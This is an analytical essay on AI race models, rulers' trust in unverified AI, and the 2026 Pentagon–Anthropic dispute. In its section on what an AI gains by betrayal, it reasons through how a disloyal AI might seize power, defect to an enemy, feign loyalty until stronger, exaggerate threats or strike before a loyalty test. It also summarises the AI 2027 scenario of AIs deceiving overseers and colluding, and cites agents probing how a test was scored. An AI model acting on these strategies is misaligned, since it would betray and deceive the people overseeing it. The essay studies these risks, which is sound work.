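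In October 1973 the Egyptians crossed the Suez Canal and broke through Israel's defences within a day, with far fewer losses than they had expected. A week later Sadat ordered an advance beyond the cover of their anti-aircraft missiles, over General Shazly's objections. It failed badly, and the Israelis crossed the canal in the other direction. Sadat dismissed Shazly that December and made him an ambassador. Shazly had been right about the advance, but his quarrels with his superiors would have given almost any ruler a reason to remove him.

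### Rulers who turned to loyalists

Hitler relied more on loyalists as his military position worsened. In March 1944 he dismissed Erich von Manstein, widely considered his best commander, after long arguments over whether to retreat. The replacement, Walter Model, was also very able, so Hitler was not yet choosing loyalty over skill. On 20 July, a group of officers tried to kill Hitler with a bomb and seize power through the Replacement Army, which trained and supplied new troops. Hitler gave command of that army to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, the same day.

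In January 1945 Hitler put Himmler, who had almost no experience of field command, in charge of the army group defending the approaches to Berlin. The army's chief of staff, Heinz Guderian, insisted that his deputy, Walther Wenck, run the group's counterattack in February. The attack stalled within days, partly because Wenck was hurt in a car crash. In March Gotthard Heinrici, a career officer, replaced Himmler.

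The bomb plot is hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger threat keeps generals loyal. Many of the plotters acted because they thought Hitler was leading Germany to ruin and hoped to end the war on better terms. McMahon and Slantchev's model leaves this motive out. The plot also gave Hitler evidence that his officers might betray him, and by 1945 no general could have saved him. Both facts favour choosing a loyalist under the simple rule at the start of this reference.

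But Hitler probably didn't reason that way. He seems to have believed that willpower could still turn the war around, so he may have thought a fanatic was the more competent choice. Historians can easily judge competence because they know how the battles ended, but Voroshilov and Amer may have looked better to Stalin and Nasser before their wars. Control by a dictator also doesn't always ruin an army. Talmadge points out that German troops kept fighting very well under Hitler's constant interference.

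Saddam also went back to guarding against his own side. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) attributes both the Iraqi military's improvement in the late 1980s and its poor performance in 1991 and 2003 to changes in what he feared. As the United States prepared to invade in 2003, Saddam worried more about another uprising like those of 1991 than about the invasion. Iraqi officials later told American researchers that he had expected the invaders to stop short of Baghdad. He left bridges standing so that he could move troops against rebels, and he kept most of his army out of the capital. He relied on Qusay, who had little military experience, to oversee the Guard, and Baghdad fell three weeks after the invasion began.

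McMahon quotes a 2003 forecast that up to 30,000 men from the Special Republican Guard and the security services would form a defensive ring around Saddam's regime. He uses it as evidence that Saddam's loyal units were strong. Their quick collapse suggests that they were much better at protecting Saddam from Iraqis than from a modern army.

Saddam Hussein would probably have lost to the Americans in 2003 even with better generals, and loyal ones might well have saved him from a revolt. His worst mistake was misjudging which threat he faced. If the invaders had stopped short of Baghdad, as they did in 1991, his precautions against a revolt might now look shrewd.

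## AI races and a ruler's willingness to trust an unverified system

No ruler has yet lost power to an AI system, so historians can't study this danger the way they have studied Saddam Hussein's fear of his generals. Much of the research on haste and caution with AI uses mathematical models of AI races. Those models usually describe companies or whole countries, and they need some changes to describe a ruler whose own AI system might overthrow him.

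### How a race model works

Many later models build on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

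A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. A rival's success is therefore as bad as a disaster when e = 1 and as good as the team's own success when e = 0.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which costs it ε/n on average. No team has a reason to change its safety when the gain equals the cost, so

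s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1.5, calculated from this formula and from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for better-informed teams.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
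| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk, although extra teams can lower it when each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Information about capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners to stay ahead.

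For a ruler, e measures how much he would lose if his rival got powerful AI first. As in Egorov and Sonin's models, this loss depends on what the victor would do to him.

### When the AI overthrows only its owner

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster caused by any team is equally bad for all of them, however careful the others were. A disloyal AI could do narrower damage by overthrowing the ruler who deployed it and leaving his foreign rival in place. The ruler can avoid that danger by not deploying the system, and he may even benefit if a less careful rival is overthrown by his own AI.

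A small change to the model, which is not in the published paper, shows how this affects safety. Suppose the loser of the race gets r instead of 0 when the winner's AI goes wrong. Balancing the gain and cost of cutting safety, as before, now gives

s = (μ/n + r)/(e + r)

The chance of disaster in the table is 25% with two uninformed teams and e = 1. It falls to 17% if r is 0.5 and to 12.5% if r is 1. Both teams take more care because losing the race is less frightening when the winner may ruin itself.

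This holds only if the betrayal stays within one country. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry that an AI far more intelligent than humans could escape control and rule every country. In that case r would be close to zero, and a ruler would gain little from letting his rival go first.

Companies that bear some of the risk they create still have reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies passing through a period of very rapid AI progress. In the model, the period lasts 18 months when the companies race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. The companies hurry because each wants to arrive first and counts only its own share of the danger it creates.

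Catastrophe is more likely under racing than under the common rule because the companies are in a contest and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap in risk. Averaged over both orders of removing the two causes, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, so making each company bear all the danger it creates would by itself close more than 60%. A ruler whose AI threatens only him is in roughly that position, so he should be much more careful than a racing company but still hastier than he would be without a rival.

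The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose a strength of competition that would produce that speed. The model can therefore compare the two causes of haste, but it can't show how fast real companies would go.

### How much a small lead matters

The most capable team doesn't always win a real race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model. If k1 and k2 are the two states' capabilities minus their safety, the first state wins with probability

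exp(m × k1) / (exp(m × k1) + exp(m × k2))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. If two states are equally able and one gains an edge of 0.15 by cutting safety, its chance of winning is 54% when m is 1 and 82% when m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting safety raises the chance of winning by more. A ruler who thinks the next AI model will decide the race therefore has more reason to skip a loyalty test than one who expects a long contest.

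The effect of information also depends on decisiveness. In one of their examples, states are safer knowing each other's capabilities when m is below about 6, and safer not knowing when it is higher. Secrecy can lead a state that wrongly thinks it is behind to take risks. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed he would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The Americans rushed to build their own. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had 40. A rumour about a rival's AI could likewise lead a ruler who was actually ahead to take risks.

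Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, which makes any race involving an autocracy riskier. They base this on evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. The assumption is reasonable for an accident that kills citizens, but it doesn't extend to a system that might overthrow the autocrat, because a ruler who is indifferent to his citizens' deaths could still care a great deal about staying in power.

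*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model by Trager and two co-authors, finds that a state that is behind gambles only if it is close enough for risk-taking to help and its rival is a bitter enemy rather than a moderately hostile one; otherwise it waits.

Progress on safety can also increase the danger from AI. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which cites a working paper by Trager and four co-authors, suggests that technical safety research alone may not make AI safe, because safety also depends on how people use the research. The decision rule from the start of this reference shows one way this could happen. A ruler facing the beatable threat accepts up to a 50% risk of betrayal, so he rejects an AI system with a 60% risk. If better training cuts the risk to 45%, he deploys it. His chance of survival rises from 40% to 44%, but the chance that an AI overthrows him rises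 from zero to 45%.

In the model from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), cheaper computing power can likewise raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with extra computing. An ally who shipped chips to a threatened ruler might therefore make him more careful or less careful.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude from them that racing carries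 three dangers.

A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the AI project before it succeeds. If the winning country loses control of a system that can defeat any army, its own army could not stop it. Whoever controls the system at home, perhaps a company or a project leader, could also use it against the government. Katzke and Futerman add that only extremely rapid progress could give one country a decisive lead, since rivals could keep up with slow progress. Such rapid progress would leave very little time to work out how to control the system.

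They present the concentration of power at home as a threat to American democracy. A would-be autocrat wants that concentration of power, as long as he controls the system himself. If a general or a chief executive controls it, that person threatens the ruler as Wallenstein did, but with a much stronger force. So this part of the trap should make a ruler fight for personal control of the project, and it gives him no reason to stop it.

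Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p therefore expects 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing. It should hold back if p is above 1/9, even if it is fairly distrustful of its rival.

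This conclusion depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If it were worth 9, the state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back. If it were worth 11, no amount of trust would make holding back the better choice. A decisive military advantage seems worth much more than 2, unless disaster almost always follows. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so the trap they describe may or may not apply to a given state.

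A state may race even if it could lose control of its own AI. In one example, the United States puts the chance of losing control of its superintelligence at 10%. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers equally bad. A government that cares only about its survival therefore takes the 10% risk. *Racing to Ruin (2026)* models competing firms and shows that stopping can be hard even when nobody wants to continue. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm would like to stop only if its rivals do. If the firms can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition.

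Agreements might help, but they have to address speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each company still gains as much from speed as before.

The assumption of a decisive advantage may also be wrong. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of essays that give different views of the main danger. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, doubts that advanced AI could wipe out a well-prepared country's nuclear weapons or provide a perfect defence against them, partly because nobody could test such an attack realistically. If he is right, both the case for racing and Katzke and Futerman's answer to it are much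 weaker. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a false belief in a decisive advantage could also start a race.

A newer model shows that the choice between pausing and racing depends heavily on whether the player is a state or a ruler. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let two states choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for both if the racing state wins. A safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −C, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is higher the more the winner takes. For two equally able states in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1), their formulas imply that a state should pause if C is above about 1.6 when its rival pauses, or above about 8.9 when its rival races.

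A state might well put C above 10, because the catastrophe could destroy it permanently. But for a ruler who expects the enemy to hang him if he loses, an AI takeover would hardly be worse than defeat. His C is therefore close to zero, and he races whatever his rival does.

His choice changes if defeat would be less terrible. With C still at zero, the same formulas imply that he should pause whatever his rival does if W is below about 0.10, and pause only if his rival does if W is between 0.10 and 0.39. A foreign threat should therefore push a ruler towards unverified AI mainly when the enemy wants to remove him rather than take a province. Roussel and colleagues write about states and don't apply their model to rulers in this way, though they acknowledge that politicians' own struggles for power can conflict with a country's long-term interest.

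### How a threat changes what an AI gains by betrayal

Nobody has measured how a foreign threat affects an AI system's loyalty, so what follows is inferred from models of generals. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general stays loyal in dangerous times because after a coup he would have to fight the enemy himself, and he gets nothing if the enemy wins. An AI system might fare better after a defeat, because a victor who captured it might keep it running as a valuable tool, much as new regimes often keep competent armies.

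In the table, an AI replaces the general with competence 2 from the earlier example. The AI gets 0.20 if the enemy wins without its help. It can also secretly help the enemy, which guarantees the enemy's victory and earns the AI a reward of 0.24. All the numbers are made up.

| What the AI does | Payoff under a threat of 2 | Payoff under a threat of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays loyal | 0.25 | 0.22 |
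| Seizes power | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Helps the enemy | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Under the smaller threat, the AI does best by seizing power, as the general did. The larger threat removes that temptation, but the AI now does better by helping the enemy than by staying loyal. A ruler who watched only for a coup would think the danger had passed. The armies Paine describes pose a similar problem when they stop plotting because they can safely let the ruler fall.

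Whether an AI could expect to benefit from an enemy victory depends on its aims. The victor might run it unchanged, retrain it to serve new masters, or delete it. Retraining would preserve the software but might not preserve its aims, so an AI that expected to be retrained might defend its ruler as hard as a general who expected the enemy to execute him. An AI with copies in several countries would have less to lose from any one country's victory.

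A rival state also gives a disloyal AI someone to defect to. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligent system could send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. Governments with little to lose would be the most tempting partners. If a ruler had no foreign enemies, his AI would have far fewer potential partners.

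The AI could also benefit from the conflict. A frightened ruler may give it more computing power, control of weapons and fewer human supervisors. A patient disloyal system would then do best to serve well during the war and betray the ruler later, when it was stronger. If its job included assessing the enemy, it would also have a reason to exaggerate the enemy's strength. Good service in a war is therefore weaker evidence of loyalty than it looks. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in controlling AI could make governments complacent.

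A disloyal AI that expects to fail a loyalty test has a reason to act before the test takes place. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar situation in which humans fear that an AI will gain the upper hand, the AI anticipates a shutdown, and each has a reason to strike first. A war that makes the ruler postpone his tests might therefore delay a betrayal but also give the AI more time to prepare.

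The argument so far assumes that an AI cares about power or survival. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly seemed to be trying to find out how a test was scored. The outcome of a war would hardly matter to a system with that aim, but the war would still matter to the ruler because it would determine how much the system controlled when its odd aim led it to cause harm.

### Who would take the risk

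Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that competition will push armies and companies to hand over control to AI even if nobody likes the result. An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, and leaders may accept some risk of extinction to avoid their own defeat. The Pentagon has officially taken the related view that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment.

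Hendrycks has also argued that the process works like natural selection, in which the states and companies that delegate most to AI gain influence while cautious ones lose it. But betrayal selects against delegation. Suppose 100 cautious rulers and 100 rulers with unverified AI all face the beatable threat from the start of this reference. About 40 of the cautious rulers survive. If the AI systems betray 30% of their rulers, 56 of the rulers with AI survive and delegation spreads, but if they betray 60%, only 32 survive and caution spreads. Hendrycks's argument is strongest when betrayal comes late, because by then the rulers who delegate have already defeated their cautious rivals.

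People who don't yet hold power may be more willing to accept AI help that they can't verify. Forethought raised this concern about coup leaders who rely on misaligned systems. Someone with a 5% chance of seizing power unaided and a 50% chance with a loyal AI would accept up to a 90% risk of betrayal if he cared only about power. But most such people also have a comfortable life to lose. If he values that life at 40% of what power is worth to him, and failure would cost him everything, he should accept a risk of at most 20%. The people who go ahead will tend to be those most optimistic about their AI's loyalty, so their confidence is poor evidence that the AI is safe.

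An autocrat already in power has strong reasons to be cautious about trusting an unverified AI system. He usually controls people through fear and rewards, but as the historian Yuval Noah Harari points out in *Nexus* (2024), terror doesn't work on software, since a chatbot has no family to threaten and can't be sent to a prison camp. He also risks more than an elected president if he loses control of the system, because he might be killed rather than voted out.

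Harari also argues that autocracies would be easier for an AI to capture. An AI that manipulated an American president would still have to deal with Congress, the courts, state governments and the press. In a highly centralised dictatorship, it would need to manipulate only one man, who is probably suspicious. Harari imagines a security system that wakes a dictator at night to warn him that his defence minister is about to murder him. The dictator must either believe the system and do whatever it tells him, or disbelieve it and risk being killed.

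Harari's historical parallel is Sejanus, who commanded the Roman emperor Tiberius's guard and controlled who could reach him. The parallel illustrates the danger well, but it also shows a weakness in the argument. In AD 31 Tiberius turned against Sejanus, and the Senate had him executed within a day. One man is easier to deceive than a whole political system, but he can act at once if someone manages to warn him. Whether an AI could capture an autocracy would therefore depend on whether the ruler had kept any source of information that the AI didn't control.

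An autocrat may have good reason to fear AI and still be easy for it to capture. How a foreign threat affects him depends on whether he recognises the danger. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers without experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A ruler who thinks his AI is only a tool, like a radar set, will see no trade-off between capability and trust, so he will buy the best one available, and more quickly in wartime.

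### How people behave in experiments and games

In most race models a disaster harms everyone, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people act when only the person taking the risk bears it. Participants played in pairs for at least five rounds, after which the game had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Each round, players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately, but it also raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. This risk was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

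Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general taste for risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. The other player's choices mattered much more. In the fullest analyses, which used 2,888 decisions by 338 people, a rival's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round.

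Players who were behind also took more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker. The effect was statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these tests and ran them after their original hypotheses failed. Still, the results count against the idea that rulers will be careful simply because they bear the risk themselves. The players bore the risk, and raising it from 60% to 90% made no visible difference to their behavior. However, they were playing a short game for modest stakes, and a ruler who might lose his life would probably think harder about such an increase.

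In Intelligence Rising, a richer simulation, teams of players act as governments and AI companies over several imagined years. They choose what to research and which policies to adopt, and human facilitators decide what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics (2024)* draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years, and reports that races tended to be destabilising and that cooperation between countries did a lot to prevent catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman cite the games as evidence that countries losing a race regularly turn to direct military conflict.

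The games show that people can reach these outcomes without a script, but they are weak evidence of what governments would do. The facilitators influenced both the results and their interpretation, and no control group played a version without a race. The players also risked nothing when they trusted a dangerous system. A better test of a foreign threat's effect would give some teams a stronger foreign rival, keep everything else the same, and record how many teams in each group deployed an AI that had not passed its safety checks.

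Military officers are closer than most players to the people who would make such decisions. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and political scientist, found with three co-authors in *Exploring the Artificial Intelligence "Trust Paradox"* (2023) that the American public supported some uses of AI more than it trusted them. He then surveyed officers at American war colleges about hypothetical AI-enabled weapons that differed in features such as how closely humans supervised them. Officers could also support a weapon they didn't trust, and they tended to trust it more when humans supervised it.

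If competition leads people to use systems they have doubts about, it would produce this gap between support and trust. But officers who say they distrust a weapon may mean that it could miss its target or hit civilians, and they have no reason to consider whether it might overthrow the government when answering a survey. Officers also don't choose their country's AI systems alone, and they face no consequences for their answers.

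*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes the ruler's choice more directly than any of these studies. An American company has an AI system that does most of its research, and its safety staff find inconclusive evidence that the system is misaligned. A Chinese rival is about two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using the system or restrict it and lose some of the lead.

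The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee narrowly votes to continue after some quick fixes. The system builds a successor that is loyal to it instead of to the company, and the American and Chinese AIs later make a secret deal against humanity's interests. In the other, the committee slows down, discovers that the system has been deceiving it and replaces the system with a safer one. The committee's members then control the most powerful technology in the world, which is the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman fear.

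Both endings are fictional, so the scenario is an illustration and not evidence that a real committee would vote either way. It includes a possibility that the models of generals leave out, in which the enemy's subordinate is also disloyal and the two subordinates make a deal. The group that wrote the scenario also supplied the 18 months and the 75% risk in Gan's model, so the scenario and the model shouldn't count as independent support for each other.

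## The United States military and AI it did not fully trust

When the United States went to war with Iran in 2026, its Defense Department was removing the AI model its commanders relied on. The department's leaders said they couldn't trust the company that made it. Court records make this the best-documented recent case of a government weighing an AI system's abilities against doubts about whom it would serve.

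This dispute is an imperfect test of claims about autocrats. The United States is not an autocracy, and nobody involved suggested that the AI might help overthrow the president. The officials also mostly distrusted the supplier, Anthropic, and said much less about hidden aims in its model, Claude. In the earlier decision rule, d would here be the chance that the supplier withholds or alters its product when the military needs it.

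### The January memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a six-page memorandum setting out the AI strategy of his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth ordered officials to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release, and to make this a primary criterion in choosing suppliers. A new "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement that wasn't set by law. He counted testing and certification among the possible obstacles, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". They had to report monthly on how fast the main projects were deploying AI. He also asked for a benchmark of "objectivity", to keep out models tuned to a social ideology,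 but the public text includes no benchmark for whether a model does what its users intend.

Hegseth didn't define "alignment." If he meant it in the technical sense, he was accepting that soldiers would use systems that might not do as intended, because he feared losing a race. That would be very close to the claim that an AI race pushes leaders to deploy systems before anyone has confirmed their loyalty. But he may have meant only that offices and rules would not yet fit together perfectly, since elsewhere in the memorandum he wrote of policies that "align" with one another. The technical meaning seems more likely in a passage about deploying AI, though even then he was probably thinking of errors and refusals rather than betrayal.

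Hegseth was much stricter about suppliers. He set a 180-day deadline for every AI contract to permit "any lawful use", and he ruled out models whose makers restricted lawful military applications. He also told programme managers to design systems so that they could replace components quickly. Because of the race, he chose capability when caution meant delay, but insisted on control when a supplier set conditions. He could hope to have both as long as several companies sold good models on his terms, but the company whose model the military used for classified work was already refusing those terms.

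### The break with Anthropic

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used Claude.

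In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions.

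Judge Lin found these threats hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential. A ruler facing the guardianship dilemma would see no contradiction, since he worries most about the independence of a subordinate he can't do without. Her reasoning is stronger if the feared danger was sabotage, because someone who really expected a company to sabotage its software wouldn't force it to deliver more. Hegseth's threats make better sense if he was worried about the veto.

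Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the military and some other users six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "betrayal", announced the supply-chain label, and promised a move to "a better and more patriotic service". He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He made the label formal on 3 March. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products.

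Fortune (2026) reported that these announcements came on the eve of the war with Iran. Hegseth presumably knew that an attack was close, and he still chose control. He also knew that this choice might leave the military with less capable AI. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an unnamed official conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government work. But the six-month phase-out let Hegseth keep using Claude in the opening months of the war, which delayed most of the loss in capability.

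### Why Claude stayed in use during the war

According to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*, two sources confirmed that the military used Claude in the weekend attack on Iran and was still using it afterwards. This is weak evidence that danger makes a government rely on AI it distrusts. Trump had announced the ban only the day before the weekend and had explicitly allowed the military to keep using Claude for six months. No organisation of that size could have replaced the software in time.

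The longer delay is more informative. Either no other model could do the work, or other models could but took a long time to install. There is good evidence that installation was slow. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 17 March 2026). Scientific American reported that staff had to remove Claude from each system separately, and that any replacement had to pass strict security reviews before it could run on a classified network. An expert told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon took months.

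Slow installation also means that the military still needs the old system until a replacement is ready. Suppose an operation succeeds with probability 0.80 using Claude, 0.76 using a rival model and 0.60 using no model. Before a rival is installed, a commander should accept up to a 25% risk that the supplier's interference will ruin the operation. Once a rival is running, he should accept at most 5%. Even if the war is just as dangerous as before, he has less reason to tolerate a supplier he distrusts once he has an alternative. These figures are invented, but the Pentagon did at first lack an alternative. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later said that it had been "solely reliant on one model".

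The order in which the military removed Claude suggests that installation caused most of the later delay. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He said the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that officers use to analyse battlefield data and find targets, had moved "months ago". The Marine Corps had ruled out using Claude in Maven by 20 March, according to Rozouvan and Barton in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

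If wartime need had been the main reason for the delay, Claude should have stayed longest in the systems closest to the fighting. Instead, Maven moved off Claude early and other classified systems took longer. But the department may have worked hardest on Maven because it mattered most, and the evidence for the timing comes from an official who was a party to the dispute.

On 20 October, Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude more than a month late, and that nobody had explained the delay. So some military systems still used Claude after the deadline, but if Michael was right, Maven wasn't one of them. In the first weeks of the war, the military probably kept Claude because it needed a model and couldn't install another quickly. By September, the more likely reason was that installing a replacement was slow.

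### Other suppliers, and a model the government still wanted

The ban led the military to look for alternatives. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that by April, generals and combatant commanders were calling small defence AI companies. The department later added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok faster than either.

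He had reason to say so. Another official told Vincent that tasks taking 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's set-up, which didn't allow staff to build AI agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

If Michael was even roughly right, by the autumn the military could choose control while giving up little capability. A ruler who dismisses his best commander may wait years for another as good, but several AI companies now release comparable models within months of each other. Close competition between suppliers lowers s1/s0 in the earlier decision rule, so a government can be strict about trust even when its enemies are dangerous.

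Michael defended using several suppliers mainly as a way to get the most capable AI, since the leading company might change every month. Buying from several also weakens each supplier's leverage over the military.

The government was more flexible about a model with no obvious substitute. In April Anthropic announced that it would make a new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity. Judge Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it, even though one of Hegseth's two supply-chain labels was still in force. White House officials also met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together on Mythos. Here the threat of cyberattacks does seem to have led the government to put capability ahead of its distrust.

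Officials also disagreed with one another, which models with a single ruler can't represent. In early September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said "We trust Anthropic". Michael replied the next day that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

### What the courts made of the distrust

Michael had set out the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He later added that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that its officials would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two limits. Having to make such a call during combat would be a serious constraint on a commander.

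Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has it. The government then backed away from that claim and argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect its own moral and political judgements. Of the arguments in the dispute, this one came closest to the fear that someone has secretly built a loyalty into a model.

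The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other companies' models, and said the difference was how much it trusted Anthropic. The department tests each new Claude model before using it, but does not explain in its records why those tests would miss a secret change. This omission weakens its case, although no existing test can rule out a well-hidden loyalty in any model, including those that replaced Claude. Since officials couldn't confirm any model's loyalty, they judged the companies instead.

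Defence officials judged Anthropic partly by how it behaved in public. Michael's memorandum lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had raised the risk. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a danger to national security, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) had earlier reported, citing a source familiar with the dispute, that senior defence officials welcomed the chance to pick a public fight.

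On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech. She struck down the label under one of the two laws Hegseth had used, and the bans on federal agencies and contractors. But she noted that the department could choose any supplier it liked. Contractors' trade associations had told the district court that their members feared the same treatment. Whatever Hegseth intended, other suppliers had learned that they might be penalized for disagreeing openly.

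On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also rejected the charge of retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

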